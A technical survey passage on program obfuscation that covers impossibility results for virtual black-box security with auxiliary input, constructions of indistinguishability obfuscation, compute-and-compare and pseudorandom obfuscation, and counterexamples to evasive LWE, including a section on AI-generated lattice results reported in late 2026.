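In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* (2008), Canetti and Dakdouk showed how to obfuscate multi-bit point functions using composable obfuscators for ordinary point functions. A multi-bit point function outputs a secret string m on the password x and nothing useful on other inputs. To hide the message 101, the owner picks a random decoy s and publishes four obfuscated password checkers, for x, x, s and x. A user tries a guess on the first checker and, if it accepts, tries the same guess on the other three. These accept, reject and accept, which encodes 101. Someone without the password sees four programs that reject every guess they try.

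The result works as encryption, with x as the key and m as the message. Canetti and Dakdouk stress that it remains meaningful even when the key is easy to guess, because an attacker can learn about the message essentially only by searching through the possible keys. Ordinary encryption schemes are guaranteed to be secure only when the key is drawn at random.

### Why iO rules out long outputs

In 2014, Brzuska and Mittelbach proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation versus Multi-bit Point Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that if iO exists, no obfuscator for multi-bit point functions is secure with dependent auxiliary input, even if the password is hard to compute from that input. Because these functions return a blank on almost every input, the pseudo-entropy theorems do not cover them, and the proof needs a different auxiliary input.

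The impossibility result applies to a security definition weaker than VBB, which makes the result stronger. Someone chooses a password x, a message m and auxiliary input z such that no efficient algorithm can find x from z. The attacker receives z and an obfuscated program that, when given x, releases either m or an unrelated random message. The obfuscator is secure if the attacker can't tell which message the program contains.

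The attack turns Barak and colleagues' tester into auxiliary input. It uses a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient observer can tell from random. Suppose m has 128 bits and G(m) has 256. Whoever prepares z draws x and m at random, computes y = G(m), and writes a circuit with x and y built in. The circuit takes a program p, runs it on x, and outputs 1 exactly when

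G(p(x)) = y.

The auxiliary input z is an iO obfuscation of this circuit. The attacker runs z on the obfuscated program and gets 1 if the program contains m, or almost certainly 0 if it contains an unrelated message.

It remains to show that z hides x, although x is written into the circuit. The argument changes z in three steps that an efficient algorithm looking for x cannot detect:

1. **Replace y with a random 256-bit string.** Making z requires y but not m, so an algorithm that found x less often after this change could be used to distinguish the outputs of G from random strings.
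2. **Observe that the circuit now almost certainly outputs 0 on every program.** G has at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, while there are 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits. The chance that a random y is an output of G at all is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, and if it is not, no program can pass the test.
3. **Replace the circuit with one of the same size that always outputs 0 and does not contain x.** The two circuits compute the same function, so iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.

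After these changes, z contains no information about x, so an algorithm can only guess the password. The changes barely affect the algorithm's chance of success, so it can do hardly any better with the real z. The proof uses the generator to hide the message and iO to hide the password.

VBB security with auxiliary input is also impossible here, because it would imply the weaker security in the definition. Composable point-function obfuscators that withstand this kind of auxiliary input are impossible too, since Canetti and Dakdouk's method would turn them into multi-bit obfuscators. The result does not rule out composable obfuscators with only grey-box security.

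### Why ordinary password checkers escape

The attack does not carry over to a password checker that outputs a single bit. The checker's answer on the right password is always 1, so there is no secret message for G to stretch. The circuit would have to test whether p(x) = 1, and anyone could use such a circuit to find the password x. Its output on a program that accepts exactly the strings beginning with 0 would reveal the first bit of x, and another 127 programs of this kind would reveal the rest of a 128-bit password. The simulator could therefore also learn the password from the auxiliary input, however well iO hid the circuit's code.

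For a similar reason, Brzuska and Mittelbach's argument does not rule out security with auxiliary input for messages whose length grows only as the logarithm of n. An 8-bit message m, for example, has only 256 possible values, so one can repeat the search for each of them. Wee extended the 2005 obfuscator to messages of this logarithmic length, for attackers without auxiliary input.

In the attack, z hides x only from people who do not know m. Someone who has both z and m can recover x with the same search, starting with a program that outputs m on every string beginning with 0. Brzuska and Mittelbach therefore weaken the definition for long messages to cover only cases where x is hard to compute even given both z and m, which excludes their own attack. They construct a multi-bit obfuscator that meets this weaker definition, assuming iO and an obfuscator for one-bit point functions that withstands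 dependent auxiliary input. Compute-and-compare obfuscation, a later and more general tool, has a similar restriction.

They left open whether iO also conflicts with that one-bit obfuscator. There is some reason to think the two are compatible, because iO can help build such an obfuscator. The owner chooses a one-way function F that never gives two inputs the same output, computes F(x), and uses iO to obfuscate the program "accept y if F(y) = F(x)". An attacker cannot tell the result from a checker for a random password, provided that F remains hard to invert for someone who has the auxiliary input. A proof that iO rules out all one-bit obfuscators of this kind would therefore imply that no such F stays hard to invert given every auxiliary input that hides x.

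### Constructions that lost their basis

Cryptographers had already used multi-bit obfuscators with auxiliary input as building blocks. If iO exists, the resulting constructions rest on a false assumption and need a new proof or a different building block, though they are not necessarily insecure.

One of them is a public-key encryption scheme by Takahiro Matsuda and Goichiro Hanaoka. It strengthens a scheme that is secure against eavesdroppers so that it also withstands attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Matsuda and Hanaoka also gave a second construction, which starts from lossy encryption. It needs the obfuscation to be secure only when the auxiliary input hides the password even from someone with unlimited computing power. Brzuska and Mittelbach's z does not hide the password x from such a person, who could work it out from the obfuscated circuit, so the second construction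 is unaffected.

Another is a three-message zero-knowledge protocol for all of NP by Bitansky and Paneth. It achieves a weak form of zero knowledge and got around an earlier impossibility result for protocols this short. It relies on composable point-function obfuscators with auxiliary input, which cannot exist if iO does. The same paper contains a three-message protocol with the more modest goal of keeping the recipient from learning a witness. This protocol uses only one-bit point functions without composition, so its assumption is not ruled out.

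The result also affects a simple method that Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai proposed in 2004. The owner hashes the password, publishes part of the hash for checking guesses, and XORs the rest with the message. The method is secure with auxiliary input in an idealised model where the hash is a truly random function that everyone can query. If iO exists, no actual hash function can provide the same security, because the auxiliary-input circuit can contain the hash function's code.

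Encryption schemes can fail in the same way. Some are designed to stay secure when information about the key leaks, as long as the key remains hard to compute. If iO exists, no secret-key scheme can guarantee this when the leaked information also depends on the message. The leak is an obfuscated circuit that contains the key and y = G(m). It decrypts any ciphertext it receives, applies G, and outputs whether the result is y. The circuit hides the key for the same reason that z hides the password, but anyone who has it can tell an encryption of m from an encryption of a random message.

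Brzuska and Mittelbach used their weaker multi-bit obfuscator to build a public-key encryption scheme that stays secure after any leak about the secret key, as long as the key remains hard to compute. Previously, researchers had used point-function obfuscation to achieve this only for secret-key encryption.

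## Whether such information could arise in practice

Cryptographers designed every auxiliary input in the impossibility proofs to make a proof work. Anyone judging a claim of black-box protection will want to know whether a real attacker could have such an input and, if not, how much the theorems matter.

### The case that the information is contrived

Garg, Gentry and colleagues raise this objection in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, although their own paper proves a result of the same kind. They call the harmful auxiliary inputs contrived and point out that each one is itself an obfuscated program. They suggest that most natural functions may have VBB obfuscations given most natural auxiliary inputs. They expect problems only where an attacker has an obvious way to use the program's code as an input, either to the program itself,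 as in the 2001 counterexample, or to another program the attacker holds.

In the activation-code example, z takes a whole program as input, runs it on 101 names and returns one bit. The things that usually leak from a software company, such as old versions, documentation and customer lists, do not do this.

The harmful z is also larger than the program it is used against. The witness-encryption version contains a list of outputs too long for the program to store, and the evaluator needs at least one input wire for every bit of the program. Padding makes the evaluator larger still. For a ten-gigabyte program with 128-bit outputs, the punctured key alone would take up about 1.3 terabytes. If the size of z were known in advance, an obfuscator could defeat it by producing a program too long for z to take as input.

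Finally, somebody has to make z, and it is hard to see why they would. Neither version of z gives anyone the source code. The version that any customer can make lets the attacker recover that customer's coin toss. Whoever makes the version that exposes a bit of the company's key already knows that bit and could send it to the attacker directly.

All of this is correct, and the theorems are a poor guide to how somebody will attack a particular product, but they are more useful for determining what a security proof has to cover.

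### Ordinary sources of auxiliary input

The point about size matters least. An opponent can make a dependent z after the company publishes its program, when the program's length is already fixed. An independent z has to exist before the key does, but its maker can set a high limit on program length, because a shorter program can be padded to fit. Garg and colleagues faced the same problem with differing-inputs obfuscation, which requires the obfuscations of two programs to be indistinguishable whenever nobody can find an input on which the programs differ. To handle an obfuscator that can use the length of z, they replaced the circuit in z with an obfuscated Turing machine, which accepts inputs of any length. This required a stronger conjecture.

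Goldwasser and Kalai use the example of Bob's two mail filters to answer the objection that such information is contrived. Alice made the second filter for an ordinary business reason, and it is an obfuscated program containing the same key as the first. No theorem shows that the two filters together leak her key, but ordinary VBB security does not rule this out, and the master-password attack on Wee's obfuscator shows that the worry is reasonable.

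The auxiliary input z in the theorem about filter functions is closer to what could arise in practice. It contains 101 formulas, their solutions and a second obfuscated program of the same kind with an unrelated key. If two companies sold filtered code generators made with the same obfuscator, a customer of both would already have the second program and could easily write down 101 formulas with known solutions. The attack itself is strange, because the attacker has to turn one company's program into the solution of an enormous formula and enter it into the other company's program. This works only if the other company's program accepts formulas that long. The attacker also gains little from this, because they get only one code, for a formula to which they do have a solution.

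Cryptographic protocols give attackers related obfuscated programs by design. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Morimae, Shirakawa and Yamakawa, 2025) includes a public-key encryption scheme in which the public key is an obfuscated password checker and the secret key is the password. To encrypt a message, the sender obfuscates a program that contains this checker and outputs the message on any input the checker accepts. The obfuscated program is the ciphertext. The program is in effect a point-filter function, with the public key as its statement and the password as its witness. An analysis of the ciphertext as an obfuscated program must allow for an eavesdropper who also holds the public key, which is built into it. The scheme's security proof needs only iO and the hardness of NP problems.

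A designer who controls everything else the attacker will see can also assume security for that particular auxiliary input and argue that it contains nothing like the known counterexamples. Garg and colleagues think this may be sound, but they note that every new application then needs its own assumption and its own argument, whereas cryptographers would like to build many systems from a few general assumptions. This approach also doesn't help a company that sells software to strangers, because the company doesn't control what its customers know.

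### One simulator for every attacker

Another reply applies even if nobody prepares z. It concerns universal simulators, which must match any attacker whose code they receive. Lemma 3.2 of Bitansky and colleagues is the equivalence already described for random circuits and independent auxiliary input. Their Lemma 3.1 states that an obfuscator has a universal simulator for every circuit in a class if and only if it is secure with dependent auxiliary input.

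The same two arguments prove both directions. Given a universal simulator, one can handle the auxiliary input z by writing it into the attacker's code. This works even if z depends on the circuit C, because the simulator must match every attacker on every circuit, including an attacker written with that circuit in mind. Conversely, the simulator for the attacker that runs its auxiliary input as a program is universal, provided that the program comes with its running time.

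Each of the two lemmas carries over one of the two impossibility theorems. Witness encryption is enough to rule out a universal simulator that works for every circuit in a class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Ruling out one that works for a random circuit requires the iO of Theorem 4.2. The first result also has a strong form, in which, for any property that queries do not reveal, some attacker can learn the property from the obfuscated program and no universal simulator can match that attacker.

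This limits the kind of security proof that is possible. A typical proof in cryptography constructs something from an arbitrary attacker, here a simulator. If an efficient algorithm can carry out the construction, that algorithm followed by the simulator it produces is a universal simulator. So if the required iO exists, nobody can prove a PRF's obfuscation secure in this way, even if no harmful z has ever been made. A proof would have to show that each attacker has a simulator without giving an efficient way to construct it. Wee's proof for password checkers does this. His simulator contains a list of the passwords that the attacker can recognise, and the proof does not give an efficient way to compile the list.

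A defender can still object that the attacker defeating the universal simulator has a contrived z in its code, and that a simulator that works for all natural attackers would be enough. The defender would then have to define exactly which attackers are natural.

### What a proof without auxiliary input is worth

If the software company had a proof that its code generator satisfies ordinary VBB security, the key would be safer than one might expect from the impossibility theorems.

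The first case is an attacker whose extra information, a string z, existed before the company drew its key. The ordinary definition covers this attacker with z written into its code, and guarantees a simulator for it. The simulator may contain facts about z that nobody could compute, but those facts were settled before the key was drawn, so they cannot reveal it. If no efficient algorithm with fixed advice can learn the first bit of the key from queries, then the attacker cannot learn it from O(C) and z. The bit that leaks in Theorem 4.2 depends on C and z together, and the ordinary definition does not protect it.

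Information z that an outsider could compute from queries does not endanger the key, because anyone who holds O(C) can run it and compute the same z. Ordinary VBB security already covers attackers who do this. A customer's list of 101 codes, or a ciphertext computed from that list and a coin toss, therefore cannot expose any property of C that queries alone would not reveal.

The remaining case is information that somebody needed the key to make, such as an update, a second product with the same key, or an encrypted backup. The ordinary guarantee does not help here. Writing z into the attacker's code would create a different attacker for each key, and each attacker's simulator could have the answer written into its code too. A proof of the ordinary guarantee does protect a company that releases one program per key and makes nothing else from the key. If the company instead ships a new version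 every month with the same key, it has no guarantee from the second month on.

### How researchers built iO

The 2014 theorems are only as credible as the evidence that witness encryption and iO exist. In 2020, Jain and colleagues derived iO from four assumptions, each in a subexponential form. Each underlying problem must therefore resist even attackers who run for a time such as 2 to the power n^0.1, which eventually exceeds every polynomial.

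*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over F_p, DLIN, and PRGs in NC^0* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) later removed the only lattice assumption from the list. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) then replaced the assumption about a very simple pseudorandom generator.

| What has to be hard | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
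| A Diffie–Hellman problem in groups with a bilinear map, which lets anyone multiply two hidden exponents once | yes | yes | yes |
| Learning with errors (LWE): solving linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly off | yes | no | no |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) over a large field: solving linear equations of which a small fraction are wrong | yes | yes | yes |
| Predicting a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits | yes | yes | no |
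| Sparse LPN: the same problem as LPN, but over bits and with few unknowns in each equation | no | no | yes |

All three constructions rely on assumptions about bilinear maps that quantum attacks break, so none would be secure against an attacker with a large quantum computer.

The impossibility theorems would still hold if someone built such a quantum computer, because they concern attackers and simulators that run on ordinary machines. But a definition of VBB security for a world with quantum computers would presumably allow a quantum simulator, which might break the obfuscation of z and read the hidden bit. Ruling out VBB security under that definition requires witness encryption or iO that withstands quantum attacks.

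### Witness encryption and iO against quantum attackers

*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, August 2026) reports that evasive LWE, an extension of LWE that plausibly resists quantum computers, gives both witness encryption for NP and iO for programs that output 0 on every input. But evasive LWE is not falsifiable, meaning that no efficient referee could check whether a claimed attack on it succeeds. The paper adds that other constructions use falsifiable assumptions in which the attacker also receives hints about the LWE problem. These assumptions were invented for the purpose, and several have since been broken.

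Nobody had built quantum-resistant iO for general programs from standard assumptions, or shown that the usual proof methods could not yield it. The assumptions behind the two 2014 theorems are therefore not equally well supported. The theorem for dependent auxiliary input needs only witness encryption, while the theorem for independent auxiliary input needs iO for the evaluator programs, which output a nonzero value on some inputs.

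The 2014 theorem also avoids extractable witness encryption, a stronger variant that an earlier route to the same result required. Garg and colleagues give a reason to doubt that variant, whether or not the attacker has a quantum computer. In their example, the statement is a signature scheme's verification key, and a witness is any message with a valid signature. The auxiliary input is an obfuscated program that contains the signing key. It takes a second program as input, signs that program's hash as the message, runs the second program on the message and signature, and outputs the resulting bit. An attacker can submit a program that uses the signature it receives to decrypt the ciphertext. The attacker then learns the encrypted bit without seeing a signature, so there may be no witness to extract.

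Garg and colleagues prove that queries to this signing program never yield a signed message, because each query reveals only one bit about the signature on a fresh message. They conjecture that the program can be obfuscated so that its code does not yield one either. If the conjecture is true, extractable witness encryption with auxiliary input does not exist.

### The lattice results of November 2026

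On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a set of AI-generated results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LWE and much other quantum-resistant cryptography are based on lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), distinguishes structured lattices, whose algebraic symmetry makes systems faster, from unstructured ones.

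The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. When the number of structured components is fixed and each has degree n, the running time is n to the power O(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. For example, with n = 1,024 and every constant equal to 1, n to the power log₂ n is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. The real constants are enormous, and CIRG estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations for the smallest parameters in the US standards.

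Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and none in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Shortly before the paper appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) made the same distinction in *Now It Can Be Told*, writing that the structured variants of LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while generic LWE apparently still does.

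CIRG's assessment does not mention obfuscation. The 2020 construction of iO uses generic LWE, and its successors use no lattice assumption, so the new algorithm does not apply to them. Evasive LWE and the assumptions with hints are stronger assumptions than LWE, so evidence that LWE is hard does not show that they are true.

One candidate closer to the affected area is a proposal for quantum-resistant iO that rests on a new problem called Equivocal LWE and on NTRU, an older problem about structured lattices. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) describes this proposal. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) lists a signature standard based on NTRU among the schemes whose security analysis the results could affect. Whether the algorithm also affects the obfuscation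 proposal depends on which algebraic structure the proposal uses and how its parameters grow.

If a construction assumed that quantum computers need subexponential time on one of the affected problems, that assumption would now be false, even though the attack's constants are enormous. The impossibility theorems are asymptotic, so such constants don't affect them, and by the same measure an attack counts even if nobody could run it. The constants do matter a great deal to someone choosing encryption for a web browser, and Ryan advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now.

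### An either/or result with no assumptions

Even if none of these constructions is secure, VBB security cannot hold everywhere, because an efficient VBB obfuscator for a class of circuits is also an indistinguishability obfuscator for that class.

To see this, take two circuits C₀ and C₁ in the class that have the same size and compute the same function. Let D be any efficient observer who looks at an obfuscated program and outputs 0 or 1. VBB security holds for every yes-or-no property, including the trivial one whose answer is always 1. Treated as an attacker on this property, D has a simulator S with

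| Pr[D(O(C_b)) = 1] − Pr[S^(C_b)(1ⁿ) = 1] | < μ(n) for b = 0 and b = 1.

S learns about the circuit only through queries, and C₀ and C₁ give identical answers, so S outputs 1 equally often for both. D's probabilities of outputting 1 on the two obfuscations therefore differ by less than 2μ(n), which is negligible, so D cannot tell the obfuscations apart. The argument also works for a weak obfuscator, because D's advantage is then below 2/p(n) for every polynomial p. Average-case VBB security is too weak for it, since C₀ or C₁ could be one of the rare circuits on which the simulator fails.

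Now apply this to the point-filter functions of an NP-complete language. If they have an efficient VBB obfuscator, they have iO, and iO for point-filter functions gives witness encryption. Theorem 4.1 then rules out the obfuscation of every class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. So at least one of the following is true:

- The point-filter functions of NP-complete languages have no efficient VBB obfuscator, even against attackers with no auxiliary input.
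- No class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has an average-case VBB obfuscator with dependent auxiliary input.

This improves on Goldwasser and Kalai's 2005 either/or theorem, whose first alternative was only that point-filter functions have no obfuscator secure with dependent auxiliary input.

A proof that iO does not exist, which a defender of VBB security might hope for, is unlikely to come soon because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. As Morimae and colleagues recall, iO exists if P = NP, since an obfuscator could then efficiently find the alphabetically first program of a given size that computes the same function. PRFs do not exist if P = NP, so in that case there would be none to obfuscate.

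### What it would cost to make the information

iO remains far from practical, so nobody could make the z of Theorem 4.2 for a real product today. This does not apply to the z that Goldwasser and Kalai use against filter functions. The costly part of that z is a second obfuscated program made with the obfuscator under attack, so if a company can afford to obfuscate its own product, somebody else can afford to make the auxiliary input.

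## Definitions that limit what the attacker may know

The harmful auxiliary inputs are unusual strings, so one response to the impossibility theorems is to keep the strong guarantee but restrict it to auxiliary inputs that meet some condition. A useful condition must exclude the strings used in the attacks but allow what attackers commonly have, such as Bob's second mail filter. Cryptographers have tried requiring that a secret stay unpredictable to someone who has the auxiliary input, that the auxiliary input be short, or that its maker publish every random choice used to make it.

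### A target value that nobody can guess

Canetti's 1997 obfuscator for password checkers already used unpredictability, since it allowed the attacker any hint from which the password was hard to compute. In 2017 two groups independently did something similar for a much larger class of programs. They assumed only that learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem about noisy linear equations, is hard.

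In *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, Wichs and Zirdelis consider programs made from a function f and a target value y. On input x, such a program outputs 1 if f(x) equals y, and 0 otherwise. A password checker is the special case where f returns its input unchanged. In *Lockable Obfuscation*, Goyal, Koppula and Waters call the target a lock and let the program output a secret message when f(x) matches it.

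For example, Alice could pick a random 128-bit code word y and publish a program that contains her decryption key. The program decrypts any ciphertext it receives and outputs 1 if the result is the code word and 0 otherwise. A friend who knows the code word can encrypt it and get a 1, while everyone else gets only zeros. The program must hide the key, which would decrypt all of Alice's mail.

The condition requires y to stay unpredictable to someone who has both f and the auxiliary input. More exactly, y needs at least n^ε bits of pseudo-entropy given both, where n is the security parameter and ε is any positive constant. Alice's program meets the condition because she drew the code word independently of her key, so even a thief who had the key could not guess the word. If the program releases a message, y must stay unpredictable given the message too. This requirement excludes the auxiliary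 input that Brzuska and Mittelbach used against multi-bit point functions, since anyone who has it and the message can find the password.

When the condition holds, a simulator that knows only the size of f and the lengths of its inputs and outputs can produce a fake program without making any queries. No efficient observer who has the auxiliary input can tell the fake program from the real one. The same simulator works for every attacker and every permitted auxiliary input. For PRFs, the 2014 theorems rule out a universal simulator if the required iO exists.

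Wichs and Zirdelis explain why it is useful to obfuscate a program that outputs 0 for everyone the security guarantee covers. They say that correctness and security serve different people. Alice's friend can predict y, so the friend benefits from the program working correctly and is not covered by the security guarantee. The program has to hide Alice's key from strangers, who cannot predict y and only ever see zeros.

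### How the obfuscated program recognises its target

The construction of Wichs and Zirdelis first encrypts f with fully homomorphic encryption and publishes the ciphertext. A user can then compute an encryption of f(x) without learning f. This leaves a much smaller program to obfuscate, one that decrypts a single ciphertext and compares the result with y.

For each bit of y, the obfuscator picks two matrices, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. When a user runs the small program, each bit of the result yields a noisy multiple of the matrix for that bit's value, with the same secret multiplier for all bits. The matrices are random, except that those that spell out y add up to zero. For instance, if y is 101, the 1-matrix for the first bit, the 0-matrix for the second and the 1-matrix for the third add up to zero.

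The user adds up the noisy multiples. If the program's result was y, the matrices cancel and leave only a little noise. Any other result gives a sum that looks random.

For a 1,000-bit target y, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose one matrix per bit, and only one of them is sure to add up to zero. If y is unpredictable enough to an attacker, the attacker cannot tell these matrices from completely random ones. Once the matrices are random, everything else is hidden under the LWE assumption. This argument needs y to have a lot of pseudo-entropy, so the full construction first stretches both f(x) and y with a pseudorandom generator and compares the stretched values.

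Goyal and colleagues' proof for lockable obfuscation needs LWE to be hard only for polynomial-time attackers, whereas constructions of iO and witness encryption usually need assumptions that hold against attackers who run for much longer. The weaker assumption is enough because the proof relies on the hidden lock and does not have to go through the possible inputs one by one.

The obfuscator's security proof assumes the condition, so anyone who uses the obfuscator has to prove that the condition holds. This can take a lot of work. For example, *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Stambler, 2026) describes a memory from which a user can read one of two messages but not both. Each message has an obfuscated program that releases its key when given the right measurement results from a set of qubits. The attacker holds the qubits, which contain the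 right results for both programs, so the auxiliary input contains the secrets that must stay unpredictable.

Stambler proves that if a measurement reads m qubits correctly in one basis except with probability ε, the chance of then guessing what they would have shown in the other basis is at most 2⁻ᵐ plus a term of order ε^(1/4). The obfuscator he uses has been proven secure only for classical auxiliary input, so he has to conjecture that it is also secure for quantum auxiliary input that leaves the accepting answers hard to guess.

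### Pseudorandom obfuscation

A PRF has no single target value, so a condition for PRFs has to concern all of its outputs. In 2025, Branco, Döttling and colleagues, in *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications*, defined pseudorandom obfuscation (PRO) with such a condition. Let f_K be a function with a random key K, let aux_K be auxiliary input that may depend on K, and write ≈ when no efficient observer can tell two things apart. An obfuscator O is a PRO if

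(full table of f_K, aux_K) ≈ (table of random values, aux_K)

implies, for a second key K′ drawn independently,

(O(f_K), aux_K) ≈ (O(f_K′), aux_K).

The condition in the first line gives the observer enough time to read the whole table, so it is stricter than the usual definition of a PRF. It excludes the key as auxiliary input, and it excludes a plain list of the function's values because the observer could compare that list with the table. The second line guarantees that a program with the right key is no more useful to an attacker who has aux_K than a program with an unrelated key.

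The witness-encryption attack meets this condition and still breaks the security guarantee, even though the condition seems a reasonable way to allow ordinary information and exclude harmful strings. Suppose obfuscated programs have size at most h. Branco and colleagues take the function's values on h² inputs and form the statement "some program of size at most h produces these values". The auxiliary input consists of two witness encryptions under this statement, the first of the bit 0 and the second of the bit 1.

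An attacker with O(f_K) has a witness, so it can decrypt the first ciphertext to 0 and the second to 1. An attacker with O(f_K′) has a program with the wrong values and cannot reliably get both results. Because the two encrypted bits are known, the attacker can check its result, which it could not do with a single encryption of an unknown random bit.

To show that the condition holds, the proof replaces the h² values with random ones. By a counting argument, the chance that some program of size h produces them is at most 2^(h − h²). For h = 10,000, the list has 100 million values and the chance is at most 2^(−99,990,000). The statement is then almost certainly false, so the ciphertexts hide their bits. The proof uses a form of witness encryption that also hides which false statement the sender used, so the ciphertexts have no detectable connection to the table. Assuming such encryption exists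 with subexponential security, this works against every function family whose full table looks random to an observer with time to read it.

The condition fails to exclude the ciphertexts because it restricts only what an attacker can learn from them using the function's outputs. An attacker cannot decrypt the ciphertexts even with all the outputs, but can decrypt them with a short program that computes those outputs, such as the obfuscated program. Compute-and-compare programs avoid this problem because an attacker who cannot predict the target value y could replace the obfuscated program with one that always outputs 0.

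### A program that prints its own ciphertext

Branco and colleagues show that PRO is impossible for general functions even without auxiliary input, by having the program itself print the harmful ciphertext.

The program can compute the ciphertext whenever someone asks for it, rather than store it. The ciphertext may be longer than h bits, and a program that contained it would then be too large to count as a witness.

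The new function's key consists of a PRF key and some random coins. The function returns the PRF's value on almost all inputs, but on the last few it returns successive pieces of a ciphertext. To make the ciphertext, it evaluates the PRF on h² inputs, forms the same statement as before, and encrypts its own entire key. The program must contain h, which takes only about log h bits, but not the h² values. An attacker who holds any obfuscated version of size at most h can read off the pieces, join them, and decrypt the result with the obfuscated program itself to recover the whole key.

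With a suitable witness encryption scheme, the ciphertext also looks random, so the new function meets the condition. The program is a Turing machine, whose description does not grow with its running time. Branco and colleagues show that PRO for circuits would give PRO for Turing machines, so neither exists in general.

The first of the two counterexamples covers every PRF with a random-looking table but requires special auxiliary input. The second needs no auxiliary input, but its function is as artificial as the program used to rule out general-purpose virtual black-box obfuscation in 2001.

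### A proof that such an obfuscator exists

The same paper proves that PRO exists for every function family with a random-looking table, if LWE and its stronger extension, evasive LWE, hold against subexponential attackers. Branco and colleagues conclude that evasive LWE is false in the form they used. That form also implies witness encryption, which is the main tool in the refutation.

They offer a pessimistic reading, in which they have merely found another counterexample to evasive LWE, and an optimistic one, which they prefer. The counterexample does not rule out iPRO, a weaker notion that gives the same guarantee as PRO but only when K and K′ compute exactly the same function. In that case, both programs produce the right values and open the ciphertexts. Every iO is also an iPRO, so anyone who believes that iO exists should believe that iPRO does too.

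Only one application in the paper, succinct witness encryption, needs the full strength of PRO. In this kind of encryption, the length of the ciphertext does not depend on the length of the witness. Branco and colleagues see no evidence that it is impossible, because the known impossibility arguments need a program that can output random-looking strings, which witness encryption does not allow. Even so, they advise "maximum caution" in building anything new on PRO.

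They also conjecture that their impossibility result does not affect PRO for puncturable PRFs. The conjecture can be true only with further restrictions on the auxiliary input, because the argument with h² values also covers puncturable PRFs.

### What went wrong with evasive LWE

LWE states that if B is a public random matrix, S a secret matrix and E a matrix of small errors, then SB + E looks random (all arithmetic is modulo some number q). Evasive LWE concerns an attacker who also receives a hint, a matrix D with small entries such that BD equals another matrix P. The attacker can multiply by the hint to get

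(SB + E)D = SP + ED,

which is a noisy version of SP. The assumption is, roughly, that the hint has no other use. If SB + E and SP + E′ together look random when E′ contains fresh errors, then SB + E should still look random to someone who has D. Auxiliary input may be present in both cases.

Unlike the errors in E′, the errors ED depend on the hint. In a 2025 conference talk, *Simple and General Counterexamples to Evasive LWE*, Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues exploit this weakness with very simple auxiliary input. They choose an odd q and publish SP − 2T, where T contains random numbers between 0 and q/2. The attacker multiplies by the hint and subtracts the auxiliary input, which leaves ED + 2T. Because the errors are small, this sum almost never wraps around modulo q, and its entries are odd exactly where those of ED are odd.

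For example, let q = 101, and suppose that one entry of SP is 37 and the matching entry of T is 20. The auxiliary input contains 37 − 2·20 = −3, which is 98 modulo 101. If the error is 3, the attacker's noisy value is 37 + 3 = 40. Subtracting 98 gives −58, which is 43 modulo 101. Since 43 is odd, the error is odd.

With enough columns, the attacker gets more equations than E has unknown entries. The equations have a solution if the attacker started from a real SB + E, and almost certainly have none if the attacker started from a random matrix. With fresh errors E′, there is no such pattern to find, so the assumption's condition holds but its conclusion is false.

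This counterexample applies to every private-coin version of evasive LWE, in which whoever chooses the matrices and the auxiliary input may keep some random choices secret. *Evasive LWE Assumptions* (Brzuska, Ünal and Woo, 2024) had already refuted three such versions individually. One technique put useful information in P and withheld P from the attacker, who can recover it by multiplying B by the hint. The paper also proposed three narrower classes of the assumption, one with public coins and two with private coins, and showed that two of the affected security proofs, including one for a witness encryption construction, still worked under these classes. The 2025 counterexample then refuted both private-coin classes as general assumptions.

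Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, in *Evasive LWE*, attacked the specific version behind the PRO construction, and also found counterexamples with public coins. One of these works when the fresh errors E′ are much larger than the errors ED. They propose a set of restrictions:

- Compute P in one fixed way, so that nobody can design a circuit whose result is correlated with the errors.
- Do not let the errors in the condition be larger than those in the conclusion.
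- Before replacing ED with fresh errors, check that the replacement is harmless in the presence of everything else the attacker sees.

Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that the assumption still holds within these limits and that the proofs relying on it can be recovered. But they think it prudent to wait until the attacks have stabilised before basing security proofs on their stricter condition. Huang, Hung and Yamada (2025), for example, found that an early attack based on obfuscation did not work as stated, though a modified version did.

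The counterexamples use matrices and auxiliary input chosen to make evasive LWE fail, so they do not by themselves break the schemes built on it. But those schemes include the leading candidates for witness encryption that resists quantum computers. Anyone extending the theorem on dependent auxiliary input to quantum attackers therefore has to rely on one of the repaired versions of the assumption.

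### A limit on length

In both of the 2014 attacks, the auxiliary input is longer than the obfuscated program. In one, it is a ciphertext that grows with a list of values that the program is too short to store. In the other, it is an evaluator that has to read the whole program. A definition that covered only auxiliary input shorter than the obfuscated program would exclude both. It would still cover a customer list or a manual for a large program, but not Bob's second mail filter, which is as long as his first.

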